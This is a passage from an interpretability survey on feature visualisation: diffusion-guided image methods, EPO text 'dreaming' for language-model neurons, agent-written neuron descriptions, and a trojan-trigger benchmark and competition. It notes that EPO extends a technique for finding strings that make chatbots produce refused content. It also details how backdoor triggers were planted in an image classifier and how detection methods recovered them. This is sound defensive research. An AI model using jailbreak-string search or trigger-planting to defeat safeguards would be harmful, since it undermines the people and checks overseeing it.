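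The theory's main prediction is that EnergyDPS stays closest to natural images for a given activation. Zhou and colleagues compared methods on this only in the two-dimensional simulation, where EnergyDPS stayed closer than dataset search and regularised optimisation. They didn't include a search through prompts. On DINOv3, they measured how far one feature's EnergyDPS pictures moved from the diffusion model's ordinary output. The distance was 0.3 between two unguided sets, 29.7 at an average activation of 6.2, and 64.7 at 16.2. Some increase is unavoidable, because pictures that all contain one feature will differ from a random set. Measuring MACO and DiffExplainer the same way would have shown whether EnergyDPS keeps the increase smaller.

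The advantage in picture quality also depends on the layer. In a later layer, EnergyDPS and MACO had almost identical QualiCLIP scores (0.428 and 0.427), although EnergyDPS still scored much better on NRQM. EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per picture on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer. Searching ImageNet for the top photographs took 4,252 seconds per feature, but recording the activations of every feature in a single pass could make the time per feature far lower.

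Zhou and colleagues also used EnergyDPS to compare 100 neurons with 100 sparse features. GPT-5.4 gave the features' pictures an average score of 2.90 and the neurons' pictures 2.24, and 74% of the features scored above 2.5, compared with 28% of the neurons. Zhou and colleagues take this as support for superposition. But Cammarata's account of InceptionV1 suggests that a neuron's pictures may share something a viewer fails to notice, and ratings from a single AI model can't show which explanation is right.

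### Matching activations, different pictures

Some methods add a second term to the objective, such as a class probability or a score for how well the picture matches a text. Zhou and colleagues tested this by guiding EnergyDPS with both one feature and CLIP's score for a long description of a great white shark under water. Across four of the resulting pictures, the CLIP score rose from 4 to 41 and the content changed markedly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. When they replaced the text with a reference photograph, the pictures increasingly resembled the photograph, again at nearly the same activation.

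The shark prompt was an extreme choice, but the experiment shows that very different pictures can excite a feature equally. A researcher who saw only the last picture and its activation would have no reason to suspect that a text prompt had shaped it. So even when MACO, DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS reach the same activation, their pictures may not be equally informative.

The argument applies to the diffusion model as well. With a text score f(x) of weight η, the sampler targets p(x)exp(βs(x) + ηf(x)). It would have the same target with no text and a different model of natural images, proportional to p(x)exp(ηf(x)). Adding text is therefore mathematically equivalent to changing the image model, although Zhou and colleagues treat the text as an outside influence and p as a neutral reference. They accept that explanations depend on the chosen diffusion model, and that a model of natural images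 may miss "non-natural but model-relevant evidence". Bocini's results on CLIP's Trump neuron suggest how much this could leave out, since nobody recognised Trump in the images that excited that neuron most.

Varying β is a better use of the extra control, as one DINOv3 feature illustrates. At low activations, EnergyDPS drew green surfaces with white lines, like a tennis court, often without a ball. At high activations, every picture contained a tennis ball, and the surroundings varied more. The low-activation pictures suggest that the feature responds to the court as well as the ball, which would have been easy to miss from the high-activation pictures alone. However, the diffusion model may have added some of the court because tennis balls and courts appear together in its training images. Testing the feature on an empty court and on a ball against a plain background would show how much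 each one matters.

### DiG-IN: changing the noise as well as the text

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) guided a diffusion model by a unit's activation before this theory existed. It used Stable Diffusion with a sampler that adds no noise after the start, so the picture depends only on the starting noise, the encoded prompt and the encoding of an empty prompt, which the model uses for comparison. *DiG-IN* optimises all three, with separate encodings for every denoising step. It generates a complete picture, backpropagates through all the steps, changes the inputs and generates again, whereas EnergyDPS adjusts the picture during generation. Because *DiG-IN* also varies the starting noise, it can reach far more images than a search over one prompt.

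To choose a starting prompt for a neuron, an AI model lists the objects in the five training photographs that activate the neuron most. Stable Diffusion generates eight images of each object, and the search begins from the object whose images activate the neuron most on average. The search is therefore less likely to find a facet that is missing from those five photographs. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that they show only one concept per neuron.

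For two neurons in the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, the best starting object was "water". One of them, neuron 494, had activations of 7.95 and 7.24 on two of its top training photographs. Two pictures made from the prompt "a photograph of a water" scored 0.02 and 2.12. After optimisation, DiG-IN's pictures scored 17.61 and 16.42. The neuron responds to a particular kind of water that the word alone doesn't specify, the sort of case Zhou and colleagues' inequality describes. But nobody had optimised the prompt, so a more precise phrase might have scored higher.

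Augustin and colleagues then compared the pictures for four water neurons. Each neuron's activation averaged between 12.7 and 18.2 on the pictures made for it, while none of the other three averaged more than 2.7 on them. This is a useful check that the DINOv3 comparison lacks. If the pictures had shown only what Stable Diffusion tends to draw for water, all four neurons should have responded similarly. The method also separated neurons for yellow leaves on the ground, withered leaves and green leaves in bushes.

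These pictures look natural but aren't typical. Those for neuron 494 scored more than twice as high as the top training photographs shown beside them, which corresponds to a very large β. Some also show the generator's faults, such as badly drawn hands and feet. Augustin and colleagues warn that the method may miss a weakness if Stable Diffusion can't depict the concept involved.

Augustin and colleagues got stronger evidence by starting from real photographs. For the class "fiddler crab", earlier work had marked one neuron as responding to the background and not to the crab. They edited a photograph to raise or lower this neuron's activation, while penalising changes to the crab. Lowering the activation from 2.24 to 0.02 removed the sand, and the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" fell from 93% to 4%. Raising the activation to 5.74 added sand and increased the confidence to 99%. As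 with the bird removed from its branch, most of the main subject stays the same, so its surroundings must account for much of the change in confidence. The edit may have altered more than the sand, however.

DiG-IN can also generate images that maximise the disagreement between two classifiers. Applied to a classifier built on CLIP and an ordinary one, it produced stone bridges that the CLIP classifier labelled "steel arch bridge". Augustin and colleagues then confirmed the error on real photographs, without using the generator. They found stone bridges with the same wrong label in a large collection of web images, and the CLIP classifier also gave this label to 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts.

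### A diagonal that steering didn't show

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* studies the diffusion model itself. The units are mainly sparse-autoencoder features from one layer of a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures in many artistic styles. Researchers usually study such a feature by steering, which means increasing it artificially while the model generates a picture, to see what it causes. The paper introduces latent visualisation by optimisation, which instead looks for what excites the feature.

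The search varies the compressed code that Stable Diffusion decodes into a picture. A feature may do different things early and late in denoising, so the researchers found up to three stages at which each feature was most often among the strongest, and ran a separate search for each stage. They penalised codes outside the decoder's normal range because those produce oversaturated pictures. The remedies for speckle used in pixel searches also helped, but different combinations worked for features and raw channels.

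For feature 9984, the optimised pictures showed coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right, at every stage and from different random seeds. The activation reached 10.6 at one stage and 7 to 8 at the others, compared with 3 to 4 in normal use. The steered pictures were greyish beige, with no consistent diagonal. Both results can be true because a feature can respond to diagonal compositions without making the model draw them. Later layers may use it for something else, or the steering may have been so strong that it disrupted the picture.

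Each search started from a steered picture, and without that start it collapsed into noise. The steered pictures had no diagonal, so the diagonal must have appeared during the optimisation. Starting from them therefore helps the evidence here, though such a start would normally weaken it. It's less clear whether real examples, such as photographs, would have revealed the diagonal anyway. The researchers write in one place that the top dataset examples clearly share the diagonal, and in another that the examples are too varied to show any common idea. The diagonal is probably easy to see in the examples once someone knows to look for it.

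The researchers judged all the results by eye, for one layer of one model, and chose the settings that gave the best-looking pictures. For another feature, stronger random movements turned a muddy texture into something like cables, which also appeared in the feature's dataset examples. That agreement is encouraging, but the examples aren't independent confirmation if they also influenced which settings looked right. Feature 9984 can easily be tested without judging appearance, by mirroring its top examples. This reverses the diagonal and leaves the objects, colours and textures almost unchanged, so if the feature responds to that diagonal, its activation should fall.

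## Writing text that excites a language model's neurons

Researchers can also search for the text that most excites a neuron in a language model. The image searches described so far work by making small changes to an image. Text can't be changed this way because a language model reads tokens, and there is no token halfway between "dog" and "example".

One way to produce text that excites a neuron is to search for an unknown feature by swapping tokens and keeping the swaps that raise the activation. Another, which researchers at Goodfire used in 2026, is to have one AI agent describe what the neuron responds to and a second agent test that guess by writing text that fits the description.

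### Why gradient ascent doesn't carry over

A computer can smoothly change a token's embedding (its vector of numbers), as DiffExplainer does for soft prompts, but the new vector usually matches no real token. That hardly matters when the prompt goes to an image generator, because people look at the picture, but here the text itself is the intended result. Replacing each vector with that of the nearest real token can leave the activation low. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) give this as the reason earlier attempts on the language model BERT failed, in *Fluent dreaming for language models*.

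Trying every possible text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10⁵⁶ texts of twelve tokens. Almost none of these are sentences, so a search that only maximises the activation produces gibberish, much as an unrestricted pixel search produces speckle.

### Token swaps and a frontier

Thompson and colleagues call their task "dreaming", since nothing about it is visual. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), extends a technique for finding strings that make a chatbot produce content it should refuse. For a text t, it maximises

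s(t) − λC(t)

Here C(t) is the text's cross-entropy. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the cross-entropy is the average of −log of these probabilities, so predictable text has low cross-entropy. Twelve-token extracts from the Pile, a large text dataset, average 3.7, which corresponds to choosing each token from about 40 equally likely ones. The researchers treat anything below 6 as within the ordinary range. The best twelve-token text is the peak of the tilted distribution from the previous section, with the language model as p and β = 12/λ.

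The gradient suggests which tokens to swap. Let g be the gradient of the objective with respect to the embedding at one position. Replacing token a with token b changes the objective by roughly

(e_b − e_a) · g

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. A single backward pass gives this estimate for the whole vocabulary, but it is reliable only for small changes, and a swap is a large one. Suppose the activation depends on one number u in the embedding, as 2u − u², and the current token has u = 0. The gradient is 2, so the estimated gain is 6 for a token with u = 3 and 2 for a token with u = 1. In fact the first swap lowers the activation by 3 and the second raises it by 1.

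EPO therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist 512 tokens for each position. It then tries 32 random swaps from the shortlist on each text and runs the model on the results to get their true scores.

The right λ varies from neuron to neuron, so the method keeps eight texts at once, each for a different λ between 0.1 and 10. At each step, it generates 256 new texts and keeps the best one for each λ. After 300 steps, the researcher has a frontier, a list of texts that each give the highest activation found at their level of fluency, and can then decide how much fluency to give up for higher activation.

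Swapping one token at a time often gets stuck. If an important word spans two tokens, changing only one makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation, even when changing both would help. EPO therefore discards all but one of its texts every 30 steps and rebuilds the population from the one it kept.

### A neuron for examples

Thompson and colleagues ran the search 60 times, from different random texts, on neuron 5 in layer 10 of the language model Pythia-12B. The table shows six of the fourteen texts they print.

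| Text | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| Select Correspond with Source (For exampl, | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| arrows kindly headed link to a topic, for EX'd example | 8.85 | 7.25 |
| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 10.13 | 7.68 |
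| following column: Thedate\*KKril%). example, | 10.16 | 8.16 |

In a single run, the last text would score higher than the first for any λ below 0.60 and lower for any λ above it. Both contain "example", so here the fluent text and the nearly unconstrained one suggest the same feature.

The first and fifth texts both end in "so for example", but their activations differ by 2.79, so the rest of the text must account for more than a quarter of the higher activation. Four of the fourteen printed texts, including the two with the highest activations, contain "percent", "percentage" or a percent sign. Thompson and colleagues don't discuss this, and it may be a coincidence. A quick way to test whether percentages matter would be to add one to the fluent text or remove them from the two texts with the highest activations.

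They suggest that the neuron responds to several example-related phrases, and that combining phrases such as "ie" and "for example" raises the activation. The table is weak evidence for this because the surrounding words also change, and one of the combined texts, "(ie example, if", scores lower than the plain "so for example". Testing the same sentence with one phrase and then with both would show whether the combination raises the activation.

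For comparison, the researchers took the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. They plotted the scores of these examples but didn't print the text, so readers can't compare the wording. At a cross-entropy of 4, the generated texts score 1 to 1.5 higher than the dataset examples. Using the search, they also found that the misspelling "exmaple" excites the neuron. Finding this in the Pile would have required a very large sample.

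Another experiment compared EPO with dataset examples from 100 million tokens of the Pile, using 50 random directions in each of seven layers. EPO reached the highest activations without a limit on cross-entropy, but when the researchers counted only its fluent texts, those with a cross-entropy below 6, the dataset examples produced slightly higher activations. For these directions, the search was therefore mainly useful for finding how strongly unusual text can activate them.

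A single run can also mislead. The highest activation in each of the 60 runs on the example neuron ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Many prompts that have nothing to do with examples can excite this neuron to levels below about 5, so a researcher whose only run reached 2.4 could easily have mislabelled it. Each run takes about 200 seconds, so 60 runs take more than three hours for one neuron.

### Later searches by activation

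Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, applied this kind of search to sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They found that the starting text strongly affected whether a search succeeded, so their method builds its starting texts token by token from the model's own predictions. It also keeps three groups of texts that don't compete with one another, so that one text with a high early score can't displace all the others.

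Cardoso and colleagues' method also inserts tokens in the middle of a text. This helps because they measure the activation at the last token. If a feature fires only on "foo", a search that only adds words at the end produces "foo foo foo", although changing the words before a single "foo" might raise the activation more. A run takes about 80 seconds. The method consistently beat EPO and two other searches across layers and kinds of feature, so some of the earlier failures must have come from the search and not from the features.

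Cardoso and colleagues describe other extensions of EPO that use a second model. One uses a large language model to generate new variations of the current texts. Another keeps the tokens with the highest activation fixed while a text diffusion model rewrites the words around them. The text becomes more natural, but the surrounding words may come from the second model, just as an image generator may add a twig to a picture of a bird.

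### Writing from a description

Cammarata's October 2026 essay describes a blind test of how good a description of a neuron is. According to DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), one agent studies when the neuron fires and writes a detailed description. A second agent sees the description, but not the neuron's weights or activations, and has to write new text that will excite the neuron.

In a test on 200 randomly chosen neurons, the researchers also asked for near misses, texts close in meaning that should not excite the neuron. Of the texts meant to excite a neuron, 76% did so strongly, and 11% of the near misses also excited it.

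The 76% covers only descriptions that the researchers could properly evaluate, and DeepTech doesn't report how many they excluded. If they excluded a quarter and we counted those as failures, the rate would be 57%. The figure also depends on the threshold for counting an activation as strong.

Still, the test is demanding because the second agent can't adjust its text to the neuron's response, so it can't exploit an odd token as EPO can. Both kinds of text are also new, so the description has to predict the neuron's response rather than summarise examples the first agent has already seen.

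The companion study in November used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from China. Tigges and colleagues report that text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. According to DeepTech, this also happened in some of the October tests. The corpus is 20 times the size of the Pile sample used for the example neuron, though the model is different. A strong response shows that the description includes something the neuron responds to, but the text may not be typical, because a writer who knows the trigger can pack several instances of it into one paragraph.

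### What a high hit rate can't show

The two rates detect different errors. If text that fits the description doesn't excite the neuron, the description is too broad or wrong. If a near miss excites it, the description is too narrow. But near misses are close to the description, so the test gives little evidence about a second feature far from it.

Suppose the first agent had described Pythia's example neuron as responding to phrases that introduce an example. The second agent would write sentences with "for example" and "for instance", and most would probably excite the neuron. It might also try near misses such as "in contrast" or "as a result", and most would probably not excite it. The description would pass with a high score, although nobody had tested percentages, the unrelated prompts that excite the neuron more weakly, or misspellings such as "exmaple", which EPO found without anyone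 thinking of it.

Tigges and colleagues also tested the descriptions in the other direction, starting from passages of text. A model that saw only the description judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This kind of test can detect a feature missing from the description, but it is not very sensitive. If half the passages excite the neuron and half are random, the model can miss one in ten of the exciting passages and still score 95%, provided it rejects all the random ones.

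In a third test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers switched the neuron off, which made the language model's predictions worse, and then substituted the predicted activations. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. They conclude that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more precisely it can be described, and acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

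In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, researchers checked automated descriptions of 50 sparse-autoencoder features by hand and found that 38% failed. Some were too broad or too narrow, and others described the input when the feature was about what the model would write next. The descriptions came from Delphi, a standard tool that works from examples that activate a feature. The researchers then built an agent that could run its own experiments, but its scores only equalled Delphi's. Either the agent's descriptions were no better, or they were better and the scores didn't reflect it.

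It is easy to mistake a neuron's prediction of the next word for a response to the input. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic but also seems to have unrelated functions. Often it is detecting that the word "boat" comes next, which his team's tool missed because it looked only at earlier words. The frontier for another Pythia neuron may also reflect prediction. All seven texts contain "not", "escaped" and "entirely" and end in "un", as in "HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un". The obvious next token is "scathed", so the neuron may help to predict that word. But the seven texts come from one run and probably descend from the same ancestor, so the words they share are weak evidence for this.

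Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the model's output in two unrelated cases. One is a prompt about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and the other is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. EPO might miss this too, because the neuron's activation is negative when it adds the name, and a search for the highest activation looks at the wrong end. The researcher would have to run a second search with the sign reversed. (Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of cases in Qwen3-32B have one main job counts the positive and negative ends of each neuron separately.)

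Searches by activation face a further difficulty in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model Goodfire chose. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to only a few groups of neurons. If the starting text never reaches a neuron's group, the search has no gradient to follow. A writer with a good description of the neuron can start with text that reaches its group.

### Which text the researchers sample

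Four days after the companion study appeared, testingthewaters (2026) raised a more general objection in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. testingthewaters praised the work but argued that its value depends on the prompts and documents behind it. People want to understand language models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and an explanation that holds for familiar text may fail there. testingthewaters asked what Goodfire's dataset contains and suggested testing text such as gibberish, system prompts, malicious prompts, patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, and "glitch tokens", which are known to make models behave strangely.

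This affects both agents in the blind test. The first agent describes the neuron from its behaviour on whatever text the researchers supply, and the second will tend to write ordinary prose unless the description suggests something else. A neuron that also responds to a glitch token could therefore easily pass the test.

There is some evidence that the choice of text can make neurons look more selective than they are. The group inneratom-ai examined neurons in two other mixture-of-experts models and found that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sent them. Grouping the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from how the tokens were grouped. The group hasn't repeated this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the router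 depends less on which token it receives. It is also still preparing a test of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

Searching by activation covers part of the list in the LessWrong post, since it produces gibberish most readily. It could also look directly for whatever a description of a neuron leaves out. When Thompson and colleagues searched for text that would make Pythia's next word "dog", they rejected every text containing "dog", because otherwise the search often just repeated the word. A researcher could similarly reject every text that a judge model classifies as fitting the description, and maximise the activation over the rest. For the example neuron, this would mean excluding "example", "i.e." and their misspellings. Finding a remaining text that strongly activates the neuron would prove the description incomplete. Finding none would be weaker evidence that the description is complete,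 because some of the 60 runs on that neuron missed even its main feature.

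## Planted triggers: which methods recover a known feature

Nobody knows which feature most units respond to, so a picture can look convincing and still be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known feature, called a trigger. They train a classifier to give a particular wrong label whenever the trigger appears in an image, which security researchers call a trojan or a backdoor. Then they test whether a method's pictures help people who don't know the trigger to identify it. If the trigger is a smiley face and the wrong label is "bullfrog", a picture that shows only a frog fails the test.

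Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, compared nine methods in this way.

### Twelve triggers in one network

They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained it a little further, with a small share of the photographs altered or relabelled. Four of the triggers were patches, small pictures pasted over part of a photograph, such as the smiley face or a clownfish. Four were styles, which give a whole photograph the colours and textures of something else, such as a jaguar's coat, without changing what it shows. The other four were objects already present in some photographs: a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. Photographs containing a fork, for example, were relabelled "cicada".

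Two of the patches and two of the styles each worked on only one class. For example, a green star made the network label a wallet "orangutan", but training taught the network to ignore the star on images of other classes. On new photographs, the patches and styles produced the planted label 82% to 100% of the time, and the natural objects did so 31% to 43% of the time.

Top dataset examples can't reveal a pasted smiley face if none of the photographs contains one, and even a photograph that does may not help much. Casper and colleagues gave images containing planted patches to 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image behind a decision. Most did little or no better than a simple edge detector at marking the patch.

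### Two objectives and several search spaces

Four of the nine methods used ordinary feature visualisation. Two of them maximised the score of the target class, and two maximised inner neurons associated with that class. In each pair, one method used the Fourier version of pixel search and the other used a CPPN. A CPPN is a small network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position, so the search varies the network's weights instead of the pixels.

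The other five looked for a patch. They pasted a candidate onto photographs of other things and measured how strongly the network then gave the target label. This objective is much closer to the definition of a trigger, because a good patch has to make the network label a photograph of something else "bullfrog". A picture that only has to maximise the "bullfrog" score can simply show a bullfrog.

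Two of the patch methods, adversarial patch and TABOR, varied the pixels directly. Two more produced the patch with BigGAN, the object generator from the monkey experiments. One changed the generator's internal activations and the other retrained its weights.

The last method, SNAFUE, pasted real images. It first made ten patches with BigGAN. It then searched about 265,000 natural images and took the 300 whose late-layer activations were most similar to the patches', leaving out any that the network already linked to the target class. Finally, it pasted each of the 300 onto test photographs and kept the ten that most raised the network's confidence in the target class.

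### What people recognised

Casper and colleagues showed ten pictures for each trigger to 100 people, who chose the trigger from eight options. The wrong options resembled the right one in colour or meaning. Each method had its own group of participants, and a tenth group saw the pictures from all nine methods. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four triggers of each type. Guessing would give 12.5%.

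| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR (pixels and a mask) | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Fourier, inner neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Fourier, class output | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| CPPN, class output | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch (pixels) | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| BigGAN, activations varied | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
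| BigGAN, weights retrained | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE (real images) | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The adversarial patch and the first BigGAN method show the effect of the search space most clearly, since both paste a patch and score it in much the same way. They did about equally well on patch triggers. On natural objects, BigGAN scored 80%, while the adversarial patch, which optimises pixels freely, scored 25%, nearly all of it from the fork. ImageNet has categories for cheeseburgers, bagels and Granny Smith apples, so BigGAN had learned to draw objects similar to three of the four natural triggers.

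SNAFUE shows a similar pattern, with 77% for natural objects and 29% for patches. A large collection of photographs contains plenty of apples but probably few emojis. Even when Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers to the collection, SNAFUE returned the correct one among its ten best images for only two of them.

The two class-output searches had the same objective, but people who saw the Fourier pictures did no better than guessing, while those who saw the CPPN pictures identified 62% of the patches. A CPPN tends to draw smooth, bold shapes, which may suit a smiley face (identified 97% of the time) or a green star (73%). People identified the strawberry patch from CPPN pictures only 1% of the time.

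The search space alone doesn't explain the results. Both BigGAN methods could draw food and utensils, but 98% of participants identified the fork from one method's pictures and 1% from the other's. Since 1% is far below chance, the second method's pictures must have led people to a wrong option. The order of the three best methods could easily change with a different set of triggers, because results on single triggers vary this much and there were only four triggers of each type.

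Participants who saw the pictures from all nine methods at once scored 49%, which is not significantly better than the best single method. If they had seen only the most successful method for each trigger, the average would have been 72%, though this figure is slightly inflated because it chooses the best methods after seeing the results. The pictures therefore contained more information than people could use, probably because they couldn't tell which method to trust.

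Casper and colleagues also gave the test to CLIP, which compared the pictures with the eight options and assigned a confidence to each option. Its average confidence in the right answer was at most 21% for any method. The researchers conclude that people are better judges, but the scoring may account for part of the gap. For seven of the methods, CLIP scored the ten pictures one at a time and the researchers averaged the results, whereas a person saw all ten together and could rely on the clearest.

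### Why nobody recovered the styles

Across the nine methods, people identified the style 14% of the time, barely better than guessing. TABOR had the highest average, 27%, although its pictures looked essentially like noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to resemble the right option more than the others. Participants had to choose an option, and coloured speckle looks more like jellybeans than like most other objects.

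A patch trigger puts the same pattern into every photograph. If x is the photograph, p the pattern and m a mask that is 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

A search can try to find the pattern p because it is the same each time. A style trigger is a rule, x′ = T(x), and the change it makes to each pixel depends on the photograph. Suppose the rule turns a photograph into its negative, so a pixel of brightness v becomes 1 − v. A pixel at 0.1 rises by 0.8, and a pixel at 0.9 falls by 0.8. Over many photographs these changes cancel, so no fixed pattern describes them, even though the rule is simple.

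*Rethinking the Reverse-Engineering of Trojan Triggers* makes the same criticism of methods that assume a fixed pattern. It observes that both kinds of trigger are associated with a hyperplane (a flat surface) in activation space, and applies its search constraints in that space rather than to the pixels.

This can't be the whole explanation, because TABOR could alter the entire image when the trigger was a style, and the Fourier and CPPN searches could have filled the picture with jaguar spots. Perhaps the network needs a recognisable object under the spots, or the ordinary features of the target class were easier for the searches to find.

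People may also find styles hard to recognise even in a good picture. Showing participants genuine restyled photographs would test this. If they couldn't pick out the jaguar's coat from those, no visualisation method could be expected to pass.

### The 2024 competition

The network also contained four natural triggers that Casper and colleagues had kept secret. In September 2023, they opened the network to other researchers with two challenges. Entrants could try to beat the 49% by submitting pictures or captions for the 12 known triggers, or they could use any method to guess the secret triggers, knowing only the target classes. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

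*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* predicted that strongly constrained pictures would do well, because people had to be able to recognise the triggers. The first challenge's results fit this prediction. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, Yun and colleagues came first and set a new record. They retrained BigGAN to draw patches, as one of the 2023 methods had done, and penalised patches that looked like the target class. They also compared the altered network's mistakes with those of an unaltered one.

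Moore and Shriver came second with a method that uses a diffusion model only at the end. It optimises a patch directly, uses a CLIP-based tool to describe it in words, and then gives the patch and description to a diffusion model, which redraws the patch more realistically. Casper and colleagues judged these the most realistic pictures in the competition.

The captions that Moore and Shriver published name the trigger for the fork, the donut and the clownfish, but not for any of the four styles. The caption for the jaguar style describes a dog standing in the grass with a toy, and the target class was the vizsla, a breed of dog. The search had apparently found the class instead of the trigger, despite a penalty meant to prevent this. The diffusion model cannot correct a wrong caption and can only make the mistake look more convincing.

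Angus Nicolson's TextCAVs came third without generating any pictures. It trains a linear layer to convert CLIP's encoding of a word into a direction v in the activation space of the network under study. The dot product v · g, where g is the gradient of the class score with respect to those activations, estimates how much the score would rise if the activations moved slightly along v. TextCAVs calculates this for a long list of words, in both the altered network and an ordinary one, and ranks the words by the difference. A word like "frog" should raise the "bullfrog" score by similar amounts in both networks, so the difference should be small, whereas a word for a planted trigger should raise the score more in the altered network.

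Tagade and Rumbelow came fourth, searching the pixels with very few constraints. They had stopped maximising the raw class score because doing so tended to hide subtler features, such as the triggers, behind the ordinary features of the class. They instead used a measure of similarity and a term that rewards varied pictures, but the ordinary features still often dominated.

### Who found the secret triggers

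A fifth entrant, Hieu Minh Nguyen (not the Nguyen who developed the generator searches), used SNAFUE for the second challenge. The table gives each entry's guesses, with the wrong ones in italics and the target class in brackets.

| Entry | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
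| Nicolson | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| Moore and colleagues | spoon | *basket* | chair | potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | spoon | carrot | chair | *Christmas tree* |
| Hieu Minh Nguyen | spoon | *barrel* | *white dog* | *boxing gloves* |

Several of the wrong answers make sense. Baskets and barrels are shaped like drums, and boxing gloves are used with punching bags. The network may well have learned these associations from ordinary photographs. If so, the methods found real features of the class outputs, but not the planted ones. Such a finding is a failure on the benchmark, though it would probably be a success in an ordinary visualisation study.

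Yun and colleagues and Nicolson may have done best because both of their methods compare the altered network with an unaltered one, which helps to separate the planted features from those the network already had. Someone examining an unfamiliar network may have no unaltered copy for comparison. Nicolson's method also lets a person test any word they choose, and *TextCAVs* (2024) presents the four correct answers as a sign of the method's potential for interactive debugging. Nicolson's own judgement may therefore explain some of the success.

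Pixel search did better on the secret triggers than it had with the public. Tagade and Rumbelow, who came last with the public, found three of the four triggers, as many as Moore and colleagues found with a diffusion model. The researchers who made the pictures could evidently recognise things in them that a crowdworker would miss. Yun and colleagues' answers may reflect their generator's training, since "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot" are both ImageNet categories.

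### How much the benchmark can establish

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a planted association may be stronger and simpler than those a network learns for itself, and that finding such triggers may be much easier than finding real faults. If so, the scores overstate how well the methods would do on an ordinary network. But strength alone doesn't explain which triggers people recovered. Almost nobody identified the style triggers, which nearly always worked on the network, while the natural objects were the easiest to identify even though they worked less than half the time. In the competition, four of the five entries found the chair, which worked on only 17.6% of photographs.

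The comparison isn't quite fair, because a chair in an ordinary photograph may be small or half hidden, and a large one in a generated picture could have a stronger effect. The simplicity of the triggers is probably a bigger concern. Each natural trigger is one familiar object with a short name, which suits image generators and word lists. None of the 12 triggers resembles a V-shaped outline, or a texture that matters only beside a particular shape.

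People in the 2023 test also chose their answer from eight options, one of which was correct. If everyone who failed to recognise the trigger had guessed evenly, the 49% would mean that about 42% had recognised it. But TABOR's noise shows that people don't guess evenly. The secret triggers provide a rough check, because people had no list of options for them. SNAFUE scored 77% on natural objects when people could choose from a list, but found only one of the four secret triggers. The drop is large, but it proves little because it comes from a single entrant and four somewhat weaker triggers.

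The test was also easier than a real audit because Casper and colleagues knew which classes they had tampered with. If a trigger worked only on photographs of one class, they gave the patch methods that class as well. An auditor would have to examine all 1,000 classes and wouldn't know whether any trigger existed.

For the natural objects, the study should also have included the simpler method of looking through photographs that the network misclassifies, which requires no generated images. To plant each of these triggers, the researchers relabelled about one training photograph in 1,500. If forks are equally common in ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, about 33 contain one, and the network would call about ten of them "cicada". Someone who looked through all the photographs that the network wrongly called "cicada" might notice the forks.

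Nearly all of this evidence concerns class outputs. Casper and colleagues found that pictures of inner neurons were less useful, and suggest that recognising a trigger involves many neurons at once, and that pictures of several neurons bring in irrelevant features. The poor results may be due as much to how they chose the neurons. They ran ordinary validation photographs through the network, doubled each late-layer neuron's activation in turn, and kept the ten neurons that raised the target class most on average. A neuron that responds only to the smiley face outputs about zero for ordinary photographs, so doubling its activation changes almost nothing. The procedure would tend to leave out the neurons that respond only to a patch or style trigger. Some of the inner-neuron searches also failed and returned plain grey images. Choosing the neurons with triggered photographs would be a much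 better test of whether inner units can reveal a planted feature, but it would require knowing the trigger already.

### Newer methods and the old ranking

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison with current methods, so we don't know whether the ranking still holds. Recent work on planted triggers has moved further towards image generators. *DISTIL* (2025) searches for triggers with a diffusion model guided by the classifier, because a search over all possible pixels may only find an adversarial perturbation, which changes the network's output without being the trigger. The natural-object scores from 2023 support using a generator, but they don't show that a diffusion model would beat BigGAN.

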